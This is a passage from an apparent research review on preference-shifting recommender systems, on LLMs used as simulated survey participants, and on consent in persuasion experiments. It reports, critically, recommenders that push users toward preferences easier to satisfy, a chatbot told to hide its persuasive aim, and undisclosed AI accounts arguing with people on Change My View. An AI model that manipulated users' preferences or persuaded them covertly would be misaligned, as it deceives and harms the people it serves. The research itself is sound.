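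Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Harman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone at least some evidence about parenthood. Asking people who have already had the experience also helps, but Moss points out a limit. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't assume her own chance is 50 per cent. Researchers who want to predict how an experience will change one person's preferences have the same difficulty, because they can measure only an average over other people.

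### Two feeds and two sets of preferences

Suppose a news site offers a calm feed and an angry one. A reader rates how much she values each from 0 to 1, uses the angry feed for a month, and then rates them both again.

| | Calm feed | Angry feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After a month of the angry feed | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose a reader at first prefers a calm feed but later prefers an angry one. With a control group and enough readers, a researcher could show that the angry feed causes this change on average. The researcher could also test Stigler and Becker's kind of explanation, in which she enjoys the angry feed more only because she now knows who is quarrelling with whom. If so, she should enjoy a feed about unfamiliar quarrels no more than she did before. But these data would not show which feed is better for her, because that depends on which preferences should count.

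We can't settle this by asking her afterwards whether she is glad she used the angry feed, because her answer will reflect her later preferences. In later work, Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which steer people's decisions by changing how a choice is presented. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

The researcher could instead ask her which preferences she would like to have. She may enjoy the angry feed but wish she didn't. Pettigrew objects that these second-order preferences can change along with the first-order ones, and that there is no general reason to give them priority.

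His own proposal is to use a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. If the calm feed leaves the reader's values as they are, it is worth 0.7 to her both now and later. The angry feed is worth 0.4 to her now and would be worth 0.8 later. If her present values have weight w and her later ones 1 − w, its overall value is

0.4w + 0.8(1 − w).

The angry feed's score is greater than 0.7 only if w is less than 0.25. With equal weights, it scores 0.6, so she should choose the calm feed. The formula shows that people who disagree about the feeds are disagreeing about w, but someone still has to choose its value. The formula also assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same to her later self as it would have to her earlier self.

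Another difficulty, Pettigrew notes, is that the answer can depend on how finely one describes the options. In his example of a man deciding whether to adopt a child, adoption scores 2 and staying childless scores 1. When the description distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted child, the score for adoption falls to 0. Pettigrew would use a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the person's selves cares about, which is far more detail than most questionnaires could collect.

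### Estimating how a recommender shifts preferences

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users' preferences.

The method starts with records of what existing recommenders showed people and what those people chose. It assumes a known rule linking preferences to choices, with people more likely to choose items that suit them. A neural network learns to estimate each user's next preferences from her history, so that the rule predicts the choice she actually made next. The designer can then simulate a new recommender by repeatedly generating a set of recommendations, predicting the user's choice and adding it to her history.

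The designer needs a baseline to judge the resulting shift. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences people would develop if they could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can observe those preferences, so they define a natural shift as the change that would occur if users received random recommendations. The designer can use this baseline in calculations, but recommending at random is not the same as having no recommender, and a natural shift isn't necessarily a good one.

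Carroll and colleagues then score what users choose by their current preferences, their initial ones and the ones they would have had after a natural shift, and add the three scores. In the two-feed example, suppose random posts would have left the reader valuing the calm feed at 0.6 and the angry one at 0.5. The angry feed then scores 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.7, and the calm feed 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.0. On current preferences alone, the angry feed would have scored higher, at 0.8 to 0.7.

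They tested this on simulated users. Some recommenders optimised only for the user's next choice, and others planned further ahead. The penalised versions optimised for the total of all three scores, and the unpenalised versions only for the score on current preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a natural shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
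| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender pushed users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and they ended up with content they would not originally have valued. The penalty largely prevented this. It improved the total score, as it was meant to, but reduced the score on current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, although it is about 30 per cent.

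These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody could observe in real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders on their network's predictions, the estimated total for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, but they were less accurate for the unpenalised recommender, which is the one a designer would most need to catch.

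The users and their environment were also artificial, and the researchers designed them so that shifting preferences would be rewarded. The assumed link between preferences and choices is a more basic limitation. Someone who believes that angry posts contain urgent news may click on them as often as someone who enjoys anger, and the method would attribute the same preference to both. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a theoretical paper, considers people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences, so they may skip posts they would have enjoyed. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up when the assumed link was somewhat wrong, but they tested this only on simulated users.

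### Why every objective has a cost

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences an AI system should try to satisfy if it can also change them. The standard model scores the result of every action with a fixed reward function, but in their model the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which the system's actions can alter. This state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the model doesn't separate correcting someone's false belief from changing their tastes.

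They define influence relative to the natural course, which is how the person's cognitive state would have developed if the system had done nothing. The 2022 paper used random recommendations as the baseline instead. Doing nothing is hard to define for a news feed, since it could mean showing an empty page or showing the newest posts first. Even a feed of the newest posts reflects earlier influence if an algorithm has already affected whom people follow, as probably happened on X.

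The 2024 paper compares eight objectives. The table applies them to the two feeds over twelve months. The assumptions are that without the system, the reader would see the calm feed and keep her original preferences, and that a month of the calm feed would restore those preferences if they had changed.

| Which preferences count | Feed chosen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has each month | Angry | Encourages changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
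| Those she has at the end | Angry | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Those she has at the start | Calm | Can lock in preferences she might have good reason to change |
| Those she would have had without the system | Calm | Gives up on helping her improve on the natural course |
| Those she has each month, with no influence allowed | Calm | May allow little more than doing nothing |
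| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Calm | Overlooks delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All sets she could have, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Calm | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

The first objective resembles that of recommenders that try to maximise clicks over a long period. Over n months, the calm feed scores 0.7n and the angry one 0.4 + 0.8(n − 1). The totals are equal after four months, and after that the angry feed's is higher. A system that plans three months ahead would choose the calm feed, and one that plans five months ahead would choose the angry one.

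Planning over a shorter period isn't a general solution. Clickbait attracts clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Sticking to someone's first preferences can also backfire. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

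The last objective in the table avoids harm according to any set of preferences the person could have, but it is very restrictive. Even one month of the angry feed is harmful according to the reader's original preferences, so the system could never show that feed.

We can't justify choosing one of these objectives over another from the numbers alone. The same numbers would fit an example about piano practice instead of the angry feed. A beginner might value practice at 0.4 before her first month and at 0.8 after it, while the value she gives to watching television falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Many people would welcome this change but object to the one caused by the feed. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which the influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics is used to describe a different situation.

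Those examples are deliberately simple. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real users. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues reasonably argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains difficult even with perfect information.

### Evidence from real users

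*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit experiments on real recommenders, as they did in the Facebook studies. The recommender also learns while researchers study its users, a further complication that a recent field experiment revealed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect lasted after it ended. The recommender had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. The evidence for this includes shifts in the categories of content users saw, which persuasion alone would not easily explain. The lasting effect could therefore be mistaken for a lasting change in what users wanted.

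The experiment suggests that people's choices may change because they have new options, as well as because they have new beliefs or new preferences. Researchers who only counted clicks could not tell which of the three had changed. The experiment did not test Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method, but that method at least takes options into account, because it uses records of what people saw as well as what they chose.

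Researchers also need data that follow the same people for longer. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems keep up with users' changing preferences, includes a dataset that follows real people over time. Such data can show how preferences develop, but to isolate a recommender's effect, researchers would still have to randomly assign who uses it.

An experiment with the two feeds could combine these precautions. Researchers would randomly assign consenting readers to one of the feeds for a month, then show everyone the same fixed selection of posts, so that differences in their choices could not come from having seen different options. They would also ask what readers believed about the posts and how much they valued each feed. Repeating the questions some months after readers had gone back to choosing their own news would show whether the new preferences lasted without the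 feed.

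## Using language models in place of human participants

The experiment with the two feeds would need hundreds of readers and take many months. A researcher could instead describe each reader to an LLM and ask it to answer as that reader would. These simulated participants are cheap, can answer any number of questions, and are not harmed by what they read. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* mentions using them to test policies and platform designs where experiments on real users would be "impractical or unethical".

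Simulation also seems to remove Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference. A real parent either reads the leaflet or doesn't, but a researcher can run the same simulated parent both ways, because the LLM keeps no memory of the first run. That gives her both Y(0), the outcome without the leaflet, and Y(1), the outcome with it, for every simulated parent. But the resulting effects are effects on the LLM, and they apply to parents only if messages change the LLM's answers as they change parents' answers.

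### From a written persona to a new opinion

The researcher first writes a persona, a short description of a person, such as a 38-year-old mother in Leeds who works part-time and scored high on agreeableness in a personality test. The researcher then adds the mother's initial opinion, for example that the HPV vaccine is 30 per cent likely to be safe. The researcher can copy this opinion from a real person's questionnaire, have the LLM guess it from the persona, or pick it at random.

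Next, she gives the LLM the message and asks what opinion this person would hold after reading it. The LLM returns a number, often with a reason written in the person's voice. To estimate a treatment effect, she repeats the procedure without the message and compares the averages. In simulations of social networks, the simulated participants also write messages to each other, and each new opinion becomes the starting opinion for the next round.

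Researchers have mostly checked network simulations by comparing the overall outcome with a mathematical model or with patterns of polarisation in real populations. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead examined a single round and compared each simulated participant with the real person it represented.

### 391 people and their simulated counterparts

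The 391 participants came from the UK and resembled its population in age, gender and ethnicity. They gave their views on a universal basic income, on penalty shootouts as a way to decide football matches, and on weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, they rated a statement from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), read three comments from Change My View, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The study produced 1,173 updates, three per participant.

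For every update, the researchers gave six LLMs the same statement and comments, along with the participant's first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores. Each LLM then predicted the participant's second answer and ranking.

| Model | Mean difference (real minus simulated answer) | p-value | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |
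| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.520 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | 0.82 |

The mean difference measures how far a model's answers lean in one direction. Pohl and colleagues tested six models, so they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Only Llama's answers leaned by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest mean difference, at about a hundredth of a step on the scale.

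The mean absolute error is the average distance between simulated and real answers, regardless of direction. GPT-5 Mini was second worst on this measure, with an error of 0.82 of a step. Its errors were large but cancelled out. If two people strongly agree with a statement, two strongly disagree, and a model answers "neutral" for all four, the differences are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Their mean is zero, even though the model missed every person's answer by two steps.

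Even the best error, 0.64, is hard to judge on its own. People's answers vary when they answer the same question twice, so no simulator could reduce the error to zero. A program that repeated everyone's first answer would have an error equal to the average size of the real changes. An LLM whose error is no lower than that predicts persuasion no better than assuming that nobody's answer changes. Pohl and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could compare the LLMs with this baseline.

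### Too neutral and too quick to change

Most of the LLMs gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. They also changed their answers more often than the participants did, but by smaller amounts. Participants tended either to keep their first answer or to move far from it. A simulated population might therefore roughly match the average shift in a real one without showing that a few people accounted for most of it.

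The LLMs' rankings of the comments had almost no relation to the participants' rankings. The average correlation for every model was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. But participants also disagreed with each other about which comments were convincing, so another person might not have predicted their rankings much better. Each LLM, by contrast, ranked the comments in much the same way whichever person it was simulating.

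The wording of the statement also affected some models more than it affected real participants. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading the comments when the statement favoured a universal basic income, but by only 0.05 when it opposed it. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively.

### Why the starting opinion matters so much

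Pohl and colleagues also had the six LLMs guess each participant's first opinion from the persona. All six produced too few extreme opinions. When the LLMs then updated these guesses instead of the real first opinions, all six gave final answers that differed systematically from the participants'.

This makes the earlier results less impressive. Three comments seldom outweigh what a person already thinks about a topic, so the first opinion contains most of the information needed to predict the second. An LLM given the first opinion can predict the second fairly accurately without modelling how people respond to arguments.

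Personas had no consistent effect. When the researchers removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both for three of the models, the mean difference sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. This test could have missed an improvement in individual predictions, because the mean difference doesn't measure individual errors. However, almost none of these traits predicted how real participants' opinions changed, so a persona could add little useful information.

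These results are a particular problem for simulations with many rounds. Even if the first round starts from real opinions, the second starts from simulated ones, which are already too neutral. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift". They didn't run several rounds to measure it, but they point out that many network simulations start from random opinions and so have the problem from the first round.

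More detailed information about a person may help. The paper on persona-prompted agents cites work by Park and others, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to LLMs. The simulated participants reproduced people's answers to a general social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This result concerns existing opinions and does not show whether an LLM can predict how a message will change them. Results for existing opinions are also mixed. Sujata Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which individuals' "digital twins" did not yet replicate their views.

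### The same replies, judged by people and by LLMs

Change My View allows a larger test, because the original posters have recorded which replies changed their minds by awarding them a delta. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (August 2026) paired each of 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with a reply to the same post that had not. They told eight LLMs to act as the post's author and decide whether a given reply had changed the author's view.

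The LLMs gave the wrong answer for 41.1 to 46.1 per cent of the replies. Since half the replies had earned a delta, tossing a coin would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, equals

1 − 2 × (share of wrong answers)

when the two outcomes are equally common. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The LLMs agreed more closely with each other, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55, so asking several models and finding that they agree is weak evidence that people would agree too.

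Models with similar error rates made opposite kinds of errors. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62 per cent of the replies that had changed the author's mind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75 per cent of those that hadn't. The instructions mattered more than the model. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the author, the share of replies it judged successful fell from 80 to 20 per cent, compared with a true share of 50 per cent. The error rate hardly changed (45.6 and 46.8 per cent). A researcher using this model could conclude that people are easily persuaded or very stubborn, depending on the wording of one instruction.

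Like people, the LLMs favoured longer replies and replies with links, but unlike people, they were less likely to accept a reply that used different words from the post. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 per cent of people and, on average, 24 per cent of the simulated authors. This gap is uncertain because only about 60 replies, or 1 per cent, were purely emotional. If it is real, simulations would underestimate how persuasive emotional appeals are, and many manipulative messages rely on them.

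Chen and colleagues' results show that an LLM's reaction to an argument is a poor substitute for the reaction of the person who received it. They don't show that LLMs are worse than people at guessing which replies had worked, because no human readers tried. Tan and colleagues' human judges did no better than chance at the related task of spotting persuadable authors. The LLMs also had no information about the authors beyond what they had posted.

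### Predicting averages

LLMs have done much better at predicting the average results of survey experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American experiments with 476 treatment effects for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond under each condition, and used the differences between the average responses as the predicted effects. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

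*Nature* published a revised version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in July 2026. Ashokkumar and colleagues again found strong correlations, including with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlations were lower for a second collection of 15 megastudies (large trials that test many interventions at once), but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

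These findings are compatible with the poor results for individuals because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, as GPT-5 Mini's did. A correlation can also be high when a model puts effects in the right order but gets their sizes wrong. If three messages have real effects of 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1.

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. An error of that size would lead researchers to recruit too few people. With a standard deviation of 30, an experiment needs about 1,570 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the chatbot's 3-point advantage over the leaflet. A researcher who trusted a simulated advantage of 6 points would recruit only about 390 per group, and would then have a 29 per cent chance of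 detecting the real effect.

Other tests have had similar results. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and others, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, which show whether an effect depends on something else. Researchers need interactions to predict who will respond to which message. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Training models on past experiments may improve the predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and the models became better at predicting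 studies they had not been trained on.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers who have no experiment to compare with often check whether simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this check on an experiment that had measured how 11 messages and exercises about climate change affected the beliefs, policy support and actions of 59,508 people in 62 countries.

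Three small LLMs predicted individual answers with an average error of roughly 25 points on a 100-point scale, close to the roughly 23 points for two standard regression formulas. But the LLMs missed the average treatment effects by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the effects were was only 0.10.

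For example, suppose the real averages are 50 without a message and 53 with it, an effect of 3 points.

| | Average without message | Average with message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Simulator A | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| Simulator B | 50 | 59 | 9 |

Simulator B's averages are closer to the real ones, but the effect it predicts is three times too large. Simulator A's averages are 10 points too high in both groups, so the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

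Choosing the more realistic simulator can therefore increase the error in the treatment effect. Li and Ji looked for the best instructions using only the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Showing the LLMs real answers from similar people gave the most realistic results, but increased this error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

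Beliefs and actions were also too closely correlated in the LLMs' answers. Among people, the correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was 0.11, while in GPT-4o mini's answers it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the instructions. A simulation with this fault could wrongly predict that Porter and colleagues' fact-checks would change vaccination intentions as well as beliefs.

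All three LLMs in this study were small and no longer new, so a stronger model might make smaller errors. But the example in the table doesn't depend on the model, so a researcher would still need to check the effects directly.

### The check that is missing where it matters most

Researchers can check a simulator's prediction of a message's effect only if they know the message's effect on real people. They can measure this with an experiment for an ordinary leaflet, but may have no ethical way to do so for a message designed to frighten a parent out of vaccinating her daughter. Human data are therefore scarcest for harmful persuasion, where simulation would be most useful because experiments may be unethical.

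It would be risky for her to test the simulator on harmless messages and assume that it works equally well on harmful ones, because manipulation may affect people in ways that ordinary argument doesn't. Simulated conversations can also differ from real ones in the feature under study. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, found more manipulative cues in synthetic dialogues than in real ones. She can't rely on realism either, given Li and Ji's results and those of Moore and colleagues, whose network scored far better on human likeness than on predicting people's answers.

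A language model that simulates participants well can help someone harm real people, even though the simulated participants cannot be hurt. Bickley describes how Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that were likely to reduce people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. He warns that someone who wanted to discourage vaccination could use a model in the same way to pick the most effective posts from a set, even if the model refused to write any.

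Researchers could also measure how quickly a simulator's accuracy falls as messages become more manipulative. They could tune it on human data for neutral messages, then test it on emotional but acceptable ones that can also be tested on people, such as graphic warnings about smoking. If its errors grew with each step towards manipulation, nobody should trust it beyond the last step checked in a human study. If they didn't grow, the case for using it slightly beyond that step would be stronger, though still not proven.

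The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, fears another form of circularity, in which simulated results enter the data used to produce later simulations. Future models would then partly be predicting the output of earlier ones.

### Screening messages before a human study

Defenders of simulation can accept much of this and still argue that it helps in choosing which messages to test. If a health service has 20 draft leaflets and money to test five, a simulator is useful as long as it picks the five better than the staff would. Bickley recommends using LLM forecasts this way, to supplement pilot studies. He also notes that in the *Nature* study, combining the LLM's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

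The benefit depends on how well the simulator ranks the leaflets. Suppose that their real effects follow a bell curve with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 2. A leaflet picked at random has an expected effect of 5 points, and the best of the 20 would have an effect of about 8.7 on average. If predicted and real effects have a correlation of r, the leaflet with the highest prediction has an expected effect of

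5 + r × 3.7.

A correlation of 0.5 gives about 6.9 points, so even a mediocre simulator provides a worthwhile gain. But a researcher shouldn't assume the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found across 70 experiments, because 20 leaflets about one vaccine differ much less than those experiments did.

Before screening leaflets with a simulator, the health service should check the simulator's ranking against the treatment effects from past experiments on similar leaflets. It should also settle the instructions before seeing any results, since Gemini's answers changed so much with the wording. Using an open-weight model would let other researchers repeat the screening, whereas a company can change or withdraw its own model without notice. The final estimate of the effect should come from human participants. The service should also test a few randomly chosen leaflets that the simulator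 rejected, to find out what the screening missed.

Researchers can also combine human and simulated answers in one estimate. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider it unreliable to replace people with simulations and mainly study ways of using LLM predictions as an additional measurement. Suppose an LLM predicts an effect of 6 points for 10,000 simulated parents. It also predicts 6 points for 500 real parents who take part in an experiment, but their answers show an effect of 3. The LLM's prediction was 3 points too high for the real parents, so the researcher subtracts 3 from the simulated 6. If both groups represent the same population, this removes the LLM's systematic error.

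The method makes the estimate more precise only if the LLM's predictions track individual answers closely. Researchers can already predict much of a person's second answer from the first, so the LLM would have to add information that the first answer doesn't contain. Pohl and colleagues' results suggest it would add little at present. The method also requires some real people to receive the message, so researchers cannot use it for messages too harmful to show anyone.

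Screening for safety is harder than screening for effectiveness. If a health service rejects a good leaflet because of a simulator's error, it loses a few points of persuasion. If researchers use a simulator to decide which manipulative messages are mild enough to show people, an underestimate can expose participants to harm. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that LLMs may underestimate the effect of emotional appeals, in which case a simulator would wrongly pass some of the messages that most need to be excluded. A high predicted effect can be a reason to exclude a message, but a low one isn't enough to show that the message is safe.

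## Consent and deception in persuasion experiments

Simulated participants can't yet replace real ones, so researchers still have to test manipulative messages on people and decide how much to tell them first. Warning participants that a chatbot is about to manipulate them may make them more guarded than they would be at home, but without the warning they haven't agreed to be manipulated.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured the effect of such a warning. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and the last saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

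Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw the label, and 6.3 among those who saw the instructions. The label probably made no difference because at least 98 per cent of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

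A consent form can therefore mention an AI without changing the result much, but revealing what the AI is trying to do may halve the persuasive effect. A vaguer warning might reduce it less, since the one tested disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment. The experiment itself relied on withholding information, because two of the three groups didn't see the instructions before they talked to the chatbot.

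### When researchers may withhold information

The Belmont Report came out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, which requires informed consent, and protecting those who are less able to do so. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the benefits as large as possible compared with the risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. A persuasion experiment that harms no one can still violate respect for persons if its participants did not give informed consent.

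The report allows researchers to withhold information from participants if this is truly necessary for the research, any hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Researchers must answer direct questions truthfully and may never hide a risk to get someone to take part. The report also distinguishes cases where disclosure would "destroy or invalidate the research" from those where it would merely inconvenience the researcher.

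The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations for research that US federal agencies carry out or fund. An ethics board may waive consent, or let researchers leave information out of the consent process, only if the study involves no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver or omission. If the study uses private information that identifies people, it must also be impracticable to do the study without identifying them. The waiver or omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards when appropriate.

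A risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. This is hard to apply to persuasion because a particular message can do serious harm even if messages of its type are common. The parent probably sees misleading claims about vaccines online most weeks, but if one more leads her to put off the vaccination, her daughter could develop a cancer that she could have avoided.

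Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code covers deception in research. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

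Experimental economists usually avoid deception altogether. They mainly worry that participants who expect researchers to lie will stop believing the instructions, which would spoil other researchers' experiments too.

### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Under the Common Rule, brief, harmless behavioural experiments with adults can also be exempt from most requirements, even if they involve deception, provided that participants agree to this in advance. Researchers must tell participants that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purpose, or misled about it, but don't have to say how.

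*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied how people's beliefs change when an AI has a hidden incentive. In the consent form, the researchers told participants that they would talk to an AI about a fictional everyday situation, that some of the language might be mildly persuasive, and that not every detail would be described beforehand "to keep the study results valid". Participants could stop at any time. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the incentive, asked participants whether it was morally wrong, and debriefed them fully.

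The consent form in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that information in the study might not be accurate. Everyone whom the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent for their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, but did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

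Warning participants that details are missing could itself make them suspicious. In a 2010 experiment on pain, Martin and Katz found that telling participants in advance that they would be misled did not detectably change the size of the placebo effect. That is encouraging, but the result may not apply to persuasion, where participants respond to arguments. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and add a condition with this kind of warning in the consent wording.

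A serious objection to asking people to agree in advance to be misled is that they don't know what they are agreeing to. A participant might not mind a chatbot that hides who runs it, but might be furious to learn that it had made up a story about a dying child. A vague consent form would cover both. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing the whole study to a separate group and asking whether they would have taken part. If many would have refused, the agreement of people who weren't told the details does little to justify deceiving them.

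### Hidden posts on Facebook

In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (*PNAS*, 2014). They wanted to know whether people pick up the emotions their friends express in writing.

A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, each positive post from a friend had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out each time the user loaded their feed. Other users lost negative posts in the same way. The omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. Control groups lost posts at random, regardless of their emotional content.

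When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When users saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. These results measure the words people wrote, which may not reflect how they felt.

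Kramer and colleagues argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Few users could have understood accepting the policy as agreeing to an experiment on their emotions. Forbes reported in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

*PNAS* published an editorial expression of concern about the paper in July 2014 but did not retract it. The journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that Cornell University had decided its own ethics programme didn't apply because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The journal was still concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

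Defenders of the experiment could point out that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has argued that people often object to a randomised comparison of two practices even though they would accept either one if a company imposed it on everyone. That is a good argument against treating experiments as worse than untested changes, but it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't have asked users for consent. The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram altered participants' feeds for months with their consent.

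The tiny average effect also doesn't show that the risk was minimal for every user. A few people who were already depressed could have been affected more than the average of one word in a thousand, and the researchers didn't know the size of the effect before they ran the experiment.

### AI accounts on Change My View

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on Change My View without telling them. The researchers have remained anonymous. They described the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, and measured success by the deltas the AI's comments earned.

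They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

| Condition | What the AI used |
|---|---|
| Generic | The title and text of the post |
| Personalization | The post and the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another LLM |
| Community Aligned | A version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment |

For the personalised condition, the LLM made its guesses from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In every condition, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and an LLM chose one through a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted that reply, usually about 15 minutes after the system detected the original post.

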